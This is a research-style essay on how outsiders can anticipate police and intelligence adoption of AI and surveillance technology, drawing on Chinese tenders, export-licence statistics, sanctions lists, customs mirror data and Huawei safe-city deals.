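Some governments say what they want before they are ready to buy it. On 18 March 2025, about two months after R1 came out, the data office of Xiamen, a port city in south-east China, published 110 possible uses of AI from 16 city departments and 18 district ones. *Notice of the Xiamen City Data Administration*, translated by CSET, lists the department, what it needs, what it hopes to achieve and whom to contact for each use. The contact details are presumably there so that companies can make a sales pitch.

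Most of the entries in the list describe harmless uses, such as finding mistakes in paperwork or helping teachers with marking. Several, mainly from district governments, concern surveillance or predictive policing. They include adding AI to "Sharp Eyes", a national programme of surveillance cameras, and to drones that patrol on their own. A few entries recommend DeepSeek by name.

A list like this appears earlier than a tender, before the department has chosen a supplier or a design. Researchers can also use it to see which office to watch. But a department can list a tool without committing any money to it. The notice mentions no budgets, and Xiamen's stated aims included promoting the local AI industry, which gives departments a reason to offer ideas they may never pay for. A department that issues a tender has to find the money, so it has presumably thought harder about whether it needs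 the tool.

Xiamen's 110 entries are unusually well suited to testing how often plans lead to tenders, because they have a fixed date, named departments and written goals, and CSET has kept archived copies. A researcher could search Xiamen's procurement notices for each entry and count how many turned into tenders, and after how long. Comparing the police entries with the harmless ones would show whether police projects are more or less likely to go ahead, or simply harder to trace. More than a year and a half has passed, so many of the projects that were going to reach a tender should have done so by now.

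### What the tenders of 2026 add

A year and a half after R1, the Minhang district force tendered for a platform to manage language-model agents and three agents to run on it, with a budget of 1.38 million yuan (roughly US$200,000).

One agent answers officers' questions about internal notices and software. Another builds profiles of new officers from personnel and training records and suggests suitable posts. The third, a surveillance agent, works with an existing algorithm called "Huiyan" ("discerning eye"), which looks for touts, or illegal resellers, in camera footage. The agent is meant to combine the movements of possible touts with records of past offenders, rank warnings by seriousness, send them to officers and write a report on where and when each person operates.

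Two of the three agents are for office work, much as Cheung and Lau had described nine months earlier, while the third goes well beyond drafting. One district is not enough to establish how typical that mixture is, but it shows that the same small contract can cover both paperwork and surveillance, which suggests that police use of language models should not be treated as only one or the other.

The tender also contains signs that the police had already adopted some AI. The winner has to connect AI agents that the Minhang police already have. The new software must also work with language models already running on the internal police network, and the city police supply the servers. Bidders can earn up to ten of the 100 points by submitting screenshots of five functions, including access to those models. A company that had never worked for the police would probably struggle to produce that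 screenshot.

The economic crime project follows the same pattern on a larger scale. Its budget was 5.04 million yuan, around US$700,000. The schedule allowed five months to build and test the system, with final acceptance due before November 2026. Officers would upload bank records in any format, and a language model would identify what each column meant and convert the records to a standard format. Officers could then ask questions in ordinary language and receive charts, timelines and draft reports. Other agents would profile and monitor companies. The system had to support at least 2,000 users. The police specified the language model that the city bureau already had.

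A tender for a language-model application can therefore give early notice of the application but reveal the underlying model only after it is in place. With facial recognition, the model and the application often arrive together, because a city buys the software as a product, sometimes with the cameras. Here the model came first, and neither document contains a purchase notice for it, so it became visible only through the later tender.

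Neither set of technical requirements mentions DeepSeek or any other model, so a researcher would find them by searching for the Chinese terms for "agent" and "large model", but not by searching for "DeepSeek". Useful search terms will keep changing, as they did in Hong Kong, where the police described the camera network to legislators without using the term "facial recognition".

The sums are far below US$22.5 million, the median value of the Chinese surveillance deals abroad for which Beraja and colleagues had figures. The Minhang project costs less than a hundredth of that. A district force can afford this from its ordinary budget, and another force could add similar software to an existing IT contract without publishing anything new.

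Other notices are weaker early signs than their dates suggest. In February 2026, five months before the police tender, the Minhang district government invited bids for a language-model platform for its own departments (*Large-Model Application Support Platform*, 2026). The national push for AI more likely led to both purchases than the first purchase led to the second, because the Minhang police were following a plan that dates from 2025 and their agents have to run on a separate network. A civilian tender could still help to predict a police one, though one pair is little evidence.

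Data purchases may be a better early sign. In July 2026 the Shanghai police offered up to 3.5 million yuan for a year's work turning the records in their internal network into what they called high-quality datasets (*Integrated Data Development Services*, 2026). Clean data are useful to almost any later AI system, so the tender suggests that more purchases are coming but doesn't show what they will be.

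### Journals and job advertisements

Police academies publish research on the tools their graduates may use. Cheung and Lau cite an article in the journal *Policing Study* that analyses how DeepSeek could help to run police video surveillance. Another, from a police college in Guangzhou, makes a theoretical case for DeepSeek as a source of "new-type public security combat power". They also cite a security industry magazine for the claim that the model can spot emerging security hotspots. Such articles show what police scholars and vendors recommend, not whether police forces have adopted it.

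Journal papers also appear too late to be a good early signal. Lin (2025), of the People's Public Security University in Beijing, published *How Does DeepSeek Empower the Modernization of Public Security Work* on 26 December 2025, ten months after the first police announcements. The paper starts from police forces' existing experience with the model, so it is a late sign of installation. It could still be an early sign of routine use if teachers at the national police university pass its ideas on to officers across the country.

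Authors' affiliations can reveal more than their arguments. *Research and Application of a Police Intelligent Early-Warning System* (Zhang and Cai, 2026) describes a system built on a large model, which models chains of events so that software can tell apart risks that look alike. One author works for Huawei and the other for the Guangdong provincial police. Whether or not the province is using the system, a vendor and a police department have worked together on it, which gives researchers a company and a buyer to look for in tender records.

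Job advertisements are the only documents in this group that describe daily work in much detail. Ryan and colleagues studied 100 advertisements from 2025 for people to review online content for Chinese companies. Employers wanted political judgement and news sense, and a few wanted speakers of Uyghur or Tibetan. The most common pay was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, below the average in big cities. In many advertisements, employers asked reviewers to give feedback on how well the automated system handled cases, which is strong evidence that the companies were using such a system and it still made mistakes.

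These jobs are at private companies carrying out censorship, not at police forces, but the same approach could work for police. A police bureau or contractor that advertises for people to correct a surveillance model's output is probably using the model, whereas a tender shows only that it intended to. Job advertisements appear late for predicting adoption, but they are one of the few ways to tell whether an installed system is working.

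### What the documents leave out

The most sensitive purchases may never appear in public documents, because an agency that wants something secret from a supplier it already trusts has no reason to advertise. Probasco and colleagues had no classified documents, and many of the requests they read were aimed at companies new to military work, so their sample probably overrepresents small and experimental projects. Public records of police purchases are likely to have the same bias, particularly for domestic intelligence agencies.

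Published documents can also leave out details. In the economic crime project, the list of functions uses only the labels "agent 1" to "agent 11" for the agents that screen companies. In Xuchang, bidders need a digital certificate to log in and download the full tender file, so the public may see little more than the notice. From the notice, a foreign researcher can learn that the police want video search equipment, but not how many faces or cars it must handle.

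Notices also disappear from the web. The military requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online. For that reason, and because the material is sensitive, they did not cite individual documents and invited readers to ask them for sources. That is understandable, but it makes their findings hard to check. Researchers who want to test a signal have to save notices as they appear, because someone searching later could not tell a tender that was taken down from one that never existed.

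A request may also come to nothing, or appear more than once. In 2026 the police in Huangpu, a central district of Shanghai, published a tender for help with analysing telecoms fraud, *Telecoms Fraud Analysis Services* (2026), and marked it "second time". The cover gives no explanation of what happened to the first. A count of notices would include two purchases where there was at most one. However, a re-run tender is better evidence of demand than a single notice, because it shows that the police still want the service after a failed attempt.

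Finally, the studies overlap. ChinaFile supplied many of the documents behind the New York Times investigation, and IPVM supplied the Tianjin set. When ChinaFile and the Times describe the same kind of surveillance, it is partly because they used the same documents.

### What can outsiders read elsewhere?

Mainland China is unusually open about what its government buys, despite its secrecy about politics. Cases from Hong Kong, Mali and Iran show that few such purchasing documents may exist for other security services.

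| Place | Purchase or project | How outsiders learned about it |
|---|---|---|
| Minhang, mainland China | AI agents for a district police force | Tender with budget, functions and timetable, before installation |
| Hong Kong | Facial recognition on street cameras | Officials' statements and a paper to legislators, before the switch-on |
| Mali | Language-model platform of the state intelligence service | Anthropic's misuse report, after deployment |
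| Iran | Browser extension that collected social media users' identities | Anthropic's misuse report, after a unit in Qom had built it |

Hong Kong's paper trail comes closest to the mainland's, but its police plan to buy directly from a chosen supplier, so there would be no tender to find. Forecasters there have to rely on officials' statements and budget papers. The projects in Mali and Iran did not need the kind of purchase that police put out to tender.

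One project from each country is not enough to show how much Mali or Iran publishes about ordinary police equipment, and both may well advertise for vehicles or cameras. The difference may also depend as much on the type of agency as on the country. The Chinese state security bureau that used Claude to write briefings on dissidents also became known through Anthropic, although China has a vast public record of police tenders. A fair comparison between countries would have to compare similar agencies, for example by counting notices from city police forces in each.

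Until somebody does that, the lack of a tender should be stronger evidence that a force isn't buying in Shanghai than in Mali or Iran. If a Shanghai district force has published no tenders for facial recognition software, that is modest evidence that it isn't buying any, because neighbouring forces do publish them.

Chinese tenders may still help to anticipate what foreign forces will do, even those that adapt an open-weight model without a Chinese vendor. The Minhang document states plainly what the agents should do, which data they need and how they should pass warnings to officers. Any force with a competent contractor could follow much the same design, and the Chinese specification could be public long before that force discloses anything about its own system.

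## Export licences, customs data and sanctions lists

A police force that buys surveillance equipment abroad creates records that its own government doesn't control. The seller may need an export licence, and customs officers in both countries record the goods. If the buyer uses the equipment to persecute people, a foreign government may put the seller on a sanctions list. These records are most useful when the buyer publishes nothing.

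Customs data cover every kind of goods but describe them crudely. Export licences are more precise but cover only products on a control list. Sanctions lists name companies whose products have already done harm.

### Counting cameras at the border

Customs officers classify goods with codes from the Harmonized System, an international list. The codes describe physical things, and none is for AI. Even for other new technologies, the UN trade categories that Beraja and colleagues used were rough matches. They included aircraft and passenger cars, presumably to capture drones and self-driving vehicles.

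An analyst therefore has to use cameras and servers as stand-ins for AI systems. Surveillance cameras fall under customs heading 8525, together with webcams and consumer digital cameras, and servers share heading 8471 with laptops. Software that a vendor sends over the internet doesn't appear in customs data.

Analysts can get more out of customs data by comparing what the exporter and the importer report about the same trade, a method called mirror data. In an invented example, an analyst suspects that the interior ministry of a closed country, X, has bought a camera network from China.

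1. The analyst downloads several years of figures for cameras from the UN's trade database, both China's exports to X and X's imports from China.
2. The analyst allows for shipping costs. Exporters usually value goods as they leave port, while importers add freight and insurance, so X's figure should be slightly higher.
3. The analyst uses ordinary years to establish the normal ratio between the two figures, and looks for a year that departs from it.
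4. The analyst divides value by quantity. An average price of $20 suggests webcams, and $500 suggests professional equipment.
5. The analyst searches for a buyer in tenders, vendor announcements and the local press.

| Year | China's reported exports to X | X's reported imports from China | Imports as a share of exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $20m | $22m | 110% |
| 2023 | $21m | $23m | 110% |
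| 2024 | $45m | $24m | 53% |

At the usual ratio, X should have reported about $50 million of camera imports in 2024, so roughly $25 million is missing from its statistics. X may have left these cameras out because a security ministry bought them, as some states do with military goods. The missing amount is also close to US$22.5 million, the median for Chinese surveillance deals whose value is known, though cameras are only part of such a deal.

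But the gap could have other causes. An importer may have understated the value to avoid duty, the goods may have left China in December and arrived in January, or X's customs officers may have used a different code. Only the fifth step, finding the buyer, can distinguish these from a secret police purchase.

Trade through a third country usually creates the opposite gap. Importers normally record where goods were made, while exporters record the last destination they know of. If a dealer in Dubai resells Chinese cameras to X, China counts them as exports to the United Arab Emirates and X counts them as imports from China, so X's figure is higher than China's figure for exports to X.

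Mirror data would also probably miss a single city's camera purchases, though it might reveal a national programme. At an assumed $500 each, a network of 5,000 cameras like Hong Kong's would cost $2.5 million. That is about 11% of X's camera imports from China in 2023, and ordinary trade can easily vary by that much from year to year.

The worst problem with camera export figures is that most cameras go to shops, offices and homes. Exports to X more than doubled in 2024, but a new supermarket chain or a building boom could have caused that, and a bank buys the same $500 cameras as the police. Knowing the exact model may not help either, since IPVM found that Hikvision had made AI a standard part of its range. The figures also don't establish when AI arrived, as Hong Kong's delay showed.

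Some closed states report no trade figures to the UN. Analysts then have only China's export figures, which include every webcam, and cannot compare them with the importer's records to look for a gap.

Trade records work better when a company makes one distinctive product, because the exporter's name then indicates what a shipment contains and researchers don't have to guess from a code. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) used a commercial trade database that identified exporters to trace shipments by MSAB, a Swedish company whose tools copy the contents of locked phones. It found that MSAB had exported such tools to India every year from 2023. Sweden's licensing authority had reported no applications or authorisations for cyber-surveillance exports in 2023. The report found no evidence that Indian agencies had used MSAB's products against critics.

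### What Europe licenses

The EU's main law on such exports is Regulation 2021/821, which came into force in September 2021. It covers "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Companies need a licence to sell listed items outside the EU. National governments decide on the licences, and the European Commission collects and publishes the figures.

The law defines cyber-surveillance items as products "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" using data from information and telecommunications systems. The listed types include equipment for intercepting phone calls and internet traffic, software for breaking into devices, and software for searching intercepted communications. Under a "catch-all" clause, an exporter who knows that the buyer intends to use an unlisted product for repression has to tell the authorities.

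Facial recognition falls mostly outside these rules. The Commission's October 2024 guidelines, circulated by the Council of the European Union (2024), exclude cameras that film people in public places. Software that searches stored video for faces can be covered, but only if it was specially designed for covert surveillance. A complete system of cameras and AI "could potentially" be covered. The catch-all clause also requires the exporter to have positive knowledge of the intended misuse, and a theoretical risk is not enough. A European company that sells facial recognition for a police force's openly installed cameras can therefore reasonably argue that it needs no licence. The licence figures mainly cover wiretapping equipment and spyware.

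Those figures come from two European Commission reports: one on 2022, which EU Monitor reproduces, and *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026), which covers 2024.

| Year | Licences issued | Applications refused | Refusals as a share of decisions | When the figures came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 115 | 35 | 23% | By January 2025 |
| 2022 | 224 | 37 | 14% | January 2025 |
| 2023 | 330 | 20 | 6% | July 2025 |
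| 2024 | 293 | 13 | 4% | June 2026 |

Refusals have become rare. National authorities may have become less strict, or exporters may have learned which applications will fail and stopped making them. The set of reporting countries may also have changed, since only 14 of the 27 member states supplied data for 2022 and for 2023. Because so few applications are refused, an application is now almost as good a sign of a planned sale as a licence.

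Of the 320 applications in 2024, 233 were for systems that intercept telecommunications, 46 for communication monitoring software and 18 for intrusion software. *Dual-use goods* (Mulassano, 2026) points out that none were for forensic tools. European companies may still have been selling these tools, since Sweden's authority told Human Rights Watch that products like MSAB's may escape the rules because they were not specially designed for covert use.

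The applications named 71 destinations, more than a third of the world's countries, so readers can learn little from a country's presence on the list. Some applications were for intrusion software, but the Commission publishes products and destinations separately, so readers can't tell which countries might have received it.

The Commission told Human Rights Watch that so few companies export these items that a combined table could reveal their identities. Human Rights Watch replies that the law requires the type of product and the destination, not the seller's name, and that its drafters wanted the public to see the two together. With only 18 applications for intrusion software in a year, a competitor could probably guess who was behind some of them, but the Commission's solution removes the information that makes the figures useful.

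### Getting round the missing column

Human Rights Watch asked all 27 EU member states for the data they had sent to Brussels, and seven supplied it. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among Europe's largest exporters of these products, refused or did not answer. Hacking Team was based in Italy and FinFisher in Germany, so the missing data covers two countries central to the history of European spyware.

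Poland's answer shows how a reader can sometimes match the list of products to the list of destinations. In 2023 Poland had applications for only one type of product, telecommunications interception systems, and refused none. Rwanda was on its list of destinations, so Poland must have licensed an interception system for Rwanda. This deduction works only for a country that exports very little. If Poland had also handled an application for spyware, the reader could not tell which product was meant for Rwanda.

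Bulgaria had supplied licence data by destination, which showed that in 2022 it had approved exports of intrusion software, interception equipment or both to Azerbaijan. Fuller documents came a month later, and Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) examines them. They are licensing records from 2018 to 2023 for Circles, a company that sells tools for locating phones and intercepting calls. The records list 15 countries, and the customers include intelligence services, police, armed forces, regional governments and private companies.

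These documents are close to what a forecaster would want, but they don't show whether Circles shipped anything. *Looking the Other Way* describes the Bulgarian and Polish licences as exports, while the later publication says more cautiously that the records establish only permission. Many of the customers had probably used such tools before. According to Human Rights Watch, authorities in eight of the 15 countries had used similar technology against journalists or civil society, so a licence for one of those countries may be for a replacement or an upgrade.

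The other weakness is delay. The official figures for 2024 came out almost 18 months after the year ended. Each Bulgarian licence was valid for one year. If other countries' licences also last a year, every licence issued in 2024 had expired before the public learned the annual total.

The law may change. The European Commission began evaluating the whole regulation in June 2026 (*Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports*, 2026), and the public consultation closed on 15 October. Human Rights Watch wants governments to report the exporter, end user, value and decision for every application, which would fix the problem of matching products to destinations. To give any warning, the reports would also have to appear within weeks, since the Xuchang tender shows that a police force can install equipment within three months of signing a contract.

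### Britain's reports and Israel's list

Britain publishes its export data faster. The print file of the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024* (2025) dates from July 2025, about seven months after the end of the year it covers. The government also publishes quarterly licensing statistics by destination, so an analyst can check a particular country without freedom of information requests. But because each quarterly release covers three months and comes out some time later, the equipment would often arrive before the licence appeared in the statistics.

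Israel matters more for spyware, because Feldstein and Kot linked 56 of the 74 governments in their inventory to firms based in Israel or connected to it. Its defence ministry keeps a list of countries to which companies may sell cyber tools. Orbach's *Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE* (2021) reported that the ministry cut the list from 102 countries to 37 in November 2021. The cut reportedly removed Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Morocco and Mexico, and left mostly countries in western Europe. iTnews' *Israel reportedly slashes list of countries that can buy cyber tech* noted that Orbach's newspaper, Calcalist, did not disclose its sources.

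The longer list was a poor guide to who would buy. Even if it included all 56 governments in the inventory, another 46 countries on it had permission but no recorded purchase. The cut was more informative, but only about past purchases. Earlier reports had named all four of the countries above as buyers of NSO's products, so their removal mostly confirmed those reports.

The shorter list did not stop the spread of spyware either, since Britain's NCSC counted more buyers in 2026 than in 2023. Some of those governments may have bought from companies outside Israel. Israel also later changed its rules. In December 2021 it required buyers to promise to use the tools only against terrorism and serious crime, and said it could shut down the systems of those who broke the promise (DW's *Israel monitoring cyber exports closer* (2021)).

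A later reform loosened Israel's export controls. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Advances Major Reform to Boost Defense Exports* (2025) announced single-stage licensing for most unclassified defence products and a much longer list of countries where companies can market them without a licence. It is unclear how far this applies to spyware. A marketing licence would be an unusually early record, because a company needs one before it can pitch to a buyer. But Israel doesn't publish these licences, and companies will no longer need them for the exempt countries.

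### Third countries and sister companies

The listed destination of an export can be misleading when the recipient is an affiliate of the exporter. Circles, which began in Cyprus and now operates from Bulgaria, came under the same ownership as NSO in 2014, and the combined group took the name Q Cyber Technologies. The Bulgarian records include licences for exports to Q Cyber and to NSO in Israel. An official table would list these only as sales to Israel, although the recipients were affiliates that sell to governments elsewhere.

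The same records suggest why one country's list can't describe the whole market. Israel dropped Morocco, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates from its list in 2021, and Bulgaria licensed NSO's sister company to sell to all three at some point between 2018 and 2023. It is unclear whether any of those licences came after Israel's change. If any did, a forecaster watching only Israel would have rated those countries less likely to buy.

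Governments have better evidence about the re-export of AI chips than of cameras or wiretapping equipment. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It did so because buyers there might pass the chips on, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Buyers with US headquarters can qualify for an exemption. Re-export also makes chips and cameras harder to count, because goods recorded as arriving in Singapore may end up somewhere else.

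### Sanctions lists

Sanctions usually come years after the abuse. The United States put NSO on its Entity List, which restricts access to American technology, in November 2021, three years after the murder of Jamal Khashoggi, whose associates had Pegasus on their phones. It added Candiru, another Israeli spyware company, at the same time, as Israel Hayom's *NSO scandal prompts Israel to limit cyber tech sales to 65 countries* (2021) reported. (The 65 in the title are the countries that Israel removed from its own list.)

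Tal Dillian's case took even longer. Dillian co-founded Circles and later founded Intellexa, another spyware company. In 2024 the US government sanctioned Dillian for a role in selling spyware that was used against journalists, dissidents and US officials. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted Dillian over the surveillance of Greek journalists and politicians. Dillian has said an appeal will follow.

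A listing names the seller but rarely its customers, so it can't show which police force will buy next. Analysts can still search for the listed companies and their founders in tenders, exhibitor lists and company registers, and widen the search with the names of owners and resellers. Customers may also change suppliers after a listing, as they did after Hacking Team and FinFisher declined.

### Models that cross no border

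An open-weight model leaves none of these traces. A police force downloads it as a file, so it doesn't appear in customs data. The force doesn't need the developer's permission or a sales contract, and putting the developer on a sanctions list doesn't remove copies already downloaded.

Governments have also chosen not to license such downloads. In January 2025 BIS introduced the first US controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The controls covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations but not open-weight ones (Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). BIS argued that the benefits of letting developers publish open models currently outweighed the risks, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. It began withdrawing the whole rule that May. The EU's control list similarly exempts most software already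 in the public domain. Its November 2025 update added quantum computers, chip-making machines and advanced computing chips, all of them hardware (Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*).

US policy on closed models moved in the opposite direction in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, and they returned on 1 July. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented, because the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said in three published opinions that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, and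 a customer had challenged the order in court.

If the department's view prevailed, people using an American model remotely, as the consultant who built Mali's platform did, could need a licence. That might stop some projects, but outsiders would learn little because US law generally keeps licence applications confidential. A licence requirement would also give security services another reason to prefer a downloaded model, like the one Mali's platform already runs on.

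Under the November 2026 rule, data centres that use controlled chips need a licence to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop customers from getting round chip controls by renting machines in third countries. The rule addresses large-scale computing for companies, and a police force needs far less to run a finished model.

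### Chips, data centres and installers

An analyst who can't observe an AI model directly might look for what a police force needs to run it, such as AI chips, data-centre contracts and installation services. The table tests these three indicators on three cases from earlier sections.

| Case | AI chips | Data-centre contract | Installation services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chengdu police, DeepSeek, February 2025 | Probably no new purchase in time | The police already had data centres | No known contract |
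| Minhang police agents, July 2026 | City police supply the servers | None in the tender | Tender nine to ten months before the deadline |
| Mali's Lakana 360 | Runs on local machines, type unknown | None known | One consultant, no known tender |

Chip statistics are the weakest of the three for finding police use of AI, though they are a better guide to who can train large models. A single server with eight top-end chips can run the full version of DeepSeek's R1, and smaller models run on much cheaper machines. If two eight-chip servers cost $300,000 each, they would make up about 0.1% of chip imports in a country that bought $500 million worth in a year. The buyer on record would often be a local computer dealer or a cloud company rather than the police force.

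A data-centre contract is a more useful sign when the customer is an interior ministry. It shows that the ministry expects to handle more data, and it may come a year or more before the software. But police also need data centres for camera footage, identity records and ordinary office work, so most such contracts would be false alarms for anyone looking for language models. In Chengdu the data centres were built before the model existed, so their construction would not have been evidence of it.

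Buying installation services is the step closest to AI reaching a police force. A published tender like Minhang's is good evidence, but trade statistics don't help find others. They record payments to foreign consultants under broad categories such as computer services, if they capture them at all. A force with capable staff needs no contractor, so there is no tender or payment to find.

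## Vendor partnerships and police cooperation

Before a police force buys a surveillance system from abroad, its government often has ties to the seller or the seller's country. Ministers may have signed a memorandum with the vendor, a state bank may have offered a loan, or officers may have trained abroad. Governments and vendors like to publicise these ties, so they are easier to find than export licences. But a press release about a statement of intent can look much like one about a working system.

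The table places each kind of tie at the stage of adoption it usually marks.

| Tie | Closest stage | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Visit, course or exchange for officers | Offer | Many countries take part, and most may buy nothing |
| Memorandum of understanding | Offer | It usually commits nobody to pay |
| New local reseller or joint venture | Offer | The partner may be looking for private customers |
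| Pilot project | Installation, on a small scale | The force may never extend it |
| Commercial contract | Purchase | The money may not arrive |
| State loan | Purchase, sometimes long after the contract | The borrower may never use it |
| Telecoms or cloud contract | Purchase of something else | The police may never get access |

### What a safe-city deal contains

A safe city is a package of technology that helps police watch public places and respond to emergencies. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, a 2019 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, identified 73 agreements for Huawei's version in 52 countries. According to the study, Huawei's package can include a command centre, cameras, video analysis, face and number plate recognition, crowd monitoring, noise detectors and social media monitoring.

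An agreement needed only one item on the list to count, so a city that bought only cameras and a control room could be included without having any AI. Different suppliers may also provide different parts of a system. In Myanmar's capital, Huawei sold the cameras but says others provided the facial recognition, according to Privacy International's *Mapping Huawei’s Smart Cities creep*.

CSIS counted memoranda, contracts and other kinds of collaboration together, including deals with private companies. An agreement could cover a whole country or a single commercial development. Later accounts of the study lost these distinctions. Shinn (2019), in *Huawei and African Safe Cities*, described the African cases as memoranda with 16 countries. The China Global South Project reported in a headline that the programme was "now active" in 12, probably leaving out the four North African countries on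 Shinn's list. The change from "memorandum" to "active" matters more than the difference in numbers, because it presents an offer as routine use.

Huawei's own totals are much higher than outside counts. In a paper for the Brookings Institution, Greitens (2020) compared three outside counts of Chinese surveillance technology, covering 18, 43 and 52 countries, with the claim in Huawei's 2018 annual report of over 700 cities in more than 100 countries. Huawei's claim at Lianyungang in 2024 was just as vague, and such a total can't show when a new customer has signed up.

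### Safe Philippines, from study to cancellation

The best-documented safe-city deal in the Philippines produced a contract and a loan but no national camera network. The police had wanted such a system under the previous president but found it too expensive, according to PTV News' *Safe PH Project to improve police response time, deter crime*. In 2016 the new president, Rodrigo Duterte, went to Beijing to ask for loans. That December the interior department sent a feasibility study to the government's economic planners, who approved it in January 2018, according to BRI Monitor's *The Safe Philippines Project Narrative*.

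Aguinaldo (2019) reported that the department signed the contract on 20 November 2018 in front of Duterte and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The presidential palace listed the deal as number 24 of 29 agreements from Xi's state visit, according to The Philippine Star's *DILG, Chinese firm to install P20-billion CCTV network* (2018). The contractor was to install 12,000 cameras in Metro Manila and Davao City within 30 months. The cameras would recognise faces and vehicles, and the contractor promised to cut crime by at least 15%.

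Rappler's *Año China-funded Safe Philippines project all Filipino* reported that the Philippines would pay 1.2 billion pesos of the project's 20.31 billion peso cost and borrow the rest on easy terms from China Eximbank, a state bank. The pilot city, Marikina, was to get 234 cameras.

In January 2019 senators left the project off a list of foreign-assisted projects that the government could fund that year. AidData, a research lab at William & Mary in Virginia, records that the project started in November 2019 and that the loan was committed on 17 June 2021. By then the 30 months had run out. The interior department dropped the project in May 2022, and Undersecretary Epimaco Densing blamed late funding, according to *DILG scraps P20 billion Safe Philippine project* (Tupas, 2022).

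The December 2016 feasibility study was an early sign of the contract, which came almost two years later, but the contract did not lead to cameras by mid-2021. The cancellation may not be final, since Densing urged the next government to carry out the project, according to Inquirer's *DILG exec urges next admin to pursue CCTV project*.

Feldstein described Safe Philippines as a Huawei contract, but the winning bidder was another Chinese company, China International Telecommunication Construction Corporation. The interior secretary, Eduardo Año, said the bidding committee had disqualified Huawei for failing to meet its specifications. AidData still lists Huawei as an implementing agency, so the company may have been a subcontractor.

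Some sources also describe the cancelled project as if it had gone ahead. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $257.9 million preferential buyer’s credit for Phase 1* still lists its status as "Implementation" because the researchers couldn't tell whether the bank had suspended or cancelled the loan. A note explains this uncertainty, but users who download only the status column won't see it. PBS NewsHour's *Is this Chinese technology a Trojan horse for spreading authoritarianism* said Chinese loans had allowed the Philippines to buy a safe city system.

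### How many announced projects work in the end?

Nobody seems to have followed CSIS's 73 agreements to see how many became working systems. A few cases show the range of outcomes.

| Project | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nairobi and Mombasa, Kenya | Huawei's equipment was in place in 2014 |
| Lahore and Islamabad, Pakistan | Cameras were in operation by January 2019 |
| Belgrade, Serbia | Huawei's network was still short of its planned coverage in 2022 |
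| Safe Philippines | The interior department cancelled it in May 2022 |
| "Spider", Russia | The contractor failed to deliver |

The firmest evidence comes from a scandal in Pakistan. *Decoding the technologies of violence* (Kamran, 2026) describes how pictures of couples in their cars, apparently from the Safe City cameras, spread on social media in 2019. Viewers could identify the people and read the number plates. The authorities said officials could not have copied the footage, but nobody disputed that it was real. The pictures are good evidence that the cameras worked, but not that they used AI.

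These cases are not a representative sample, so they can't be used to calculate a completion rate. AidData's project records come closest to allowing that, because they code pledges, commitments, implementation, completion, suspension and cancellation separately. AidData and the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, have identified 155 Chinese state-financed projects from 2000 to 2017 that used or enabled AI, worth about $4.5 billion in total, or $29 million each on average. *AidData and RAND release new dataset, report on China’s AI exports* (Solomon, 2023) puts them in 51 countries, while the dataset's own page, *China’s AI Exports Database (CAIED)* (Bouey, Hu and colleagues, 2023), gives 65.

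The dataset came out in December 2023, six years after its last projects, so it cannot be used to spot new purchases early. The delay does help in testing old announcements, because even the newest projects have now had nine years to open. A researcher could check each one against the local press instead of relying on the dataset's status code.

Outsiders also find it hard to check what a finished system achieves, and a vendor's claims about results can be badly wrong even when its claims about customers are right. Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46% in 2015 in the Kenyan regions its systems covered. Kenya's police reported a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa, and by 2017 reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the installation.

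### Loans, telecoms and the cloud

The Philippine loan came two and a half years after the contract, so it was a poor early signal. Beraja and colleagues also found that Chinese aid in general did not predict purchases. A loan is more useful as a sign that a signed project might go ahead.

Infrastructure may give an earlier signal. Solomon reports that China's state-financed AI exports grew fivefold between 2005 and 2011, mainly through data centres and fibre-optic cables, and that applications such as facial and speech recognition became more important later. This pattern describes the whole market, so it doesn't show that the countries that bought cables later bought facial recognition.

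Huawei's sales of cloud computing and digital government services raise the same problem. CSIS found 70 such agreements in 41 countries, according to Axios' *Huawei's cloud services find government buyers* (2021). In CSIS's *Huawei's Global Cloud Strategy*, 77% of the deals are in countries that Freedom House, a US group that rates political freedom, calls "not free" or "partly free", and 72% are in middle-income countries. For safe cities, both figures are 71%. Because the customers are so similar, a cloud deal could seem to predict a safe city when Huawei may simply be selling all its products to the same kind of country. Contract dates would help to settle this. If the cloud contract usually came first in countries with both, and countries with neither rarely bought a safe city first, telecoms deals would belong on a watch list.

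Sometimes police surveillance is part of a telecoms project from the start. According to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, Russia shared technology with the Iranian mobile operator Ariantel to help Iran build its own version of SORM, the system that the FSB, Russia's domestic intelligence agency, uses to intercept calls, messages and internet traffic. An outsider who knew only about a deal with a phone company would have had little reason to connect it with the police.

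### Training and state visits

Police cooperation is often the earliest public tie, as with the Ecuadorian colonel who sought Chinese training at Lianyungang, but there is little evidence that courses lead to purchases. Attending a course commits a force to very little. Training can also follow a purchase, because officers need to learn how to use a new system. Testing whether courses lead to purchases would require the date of each course, the country of each trainee and the date of any first purchase, for countries that bought and countries that didn't. Nobody appears to have assembled this data.

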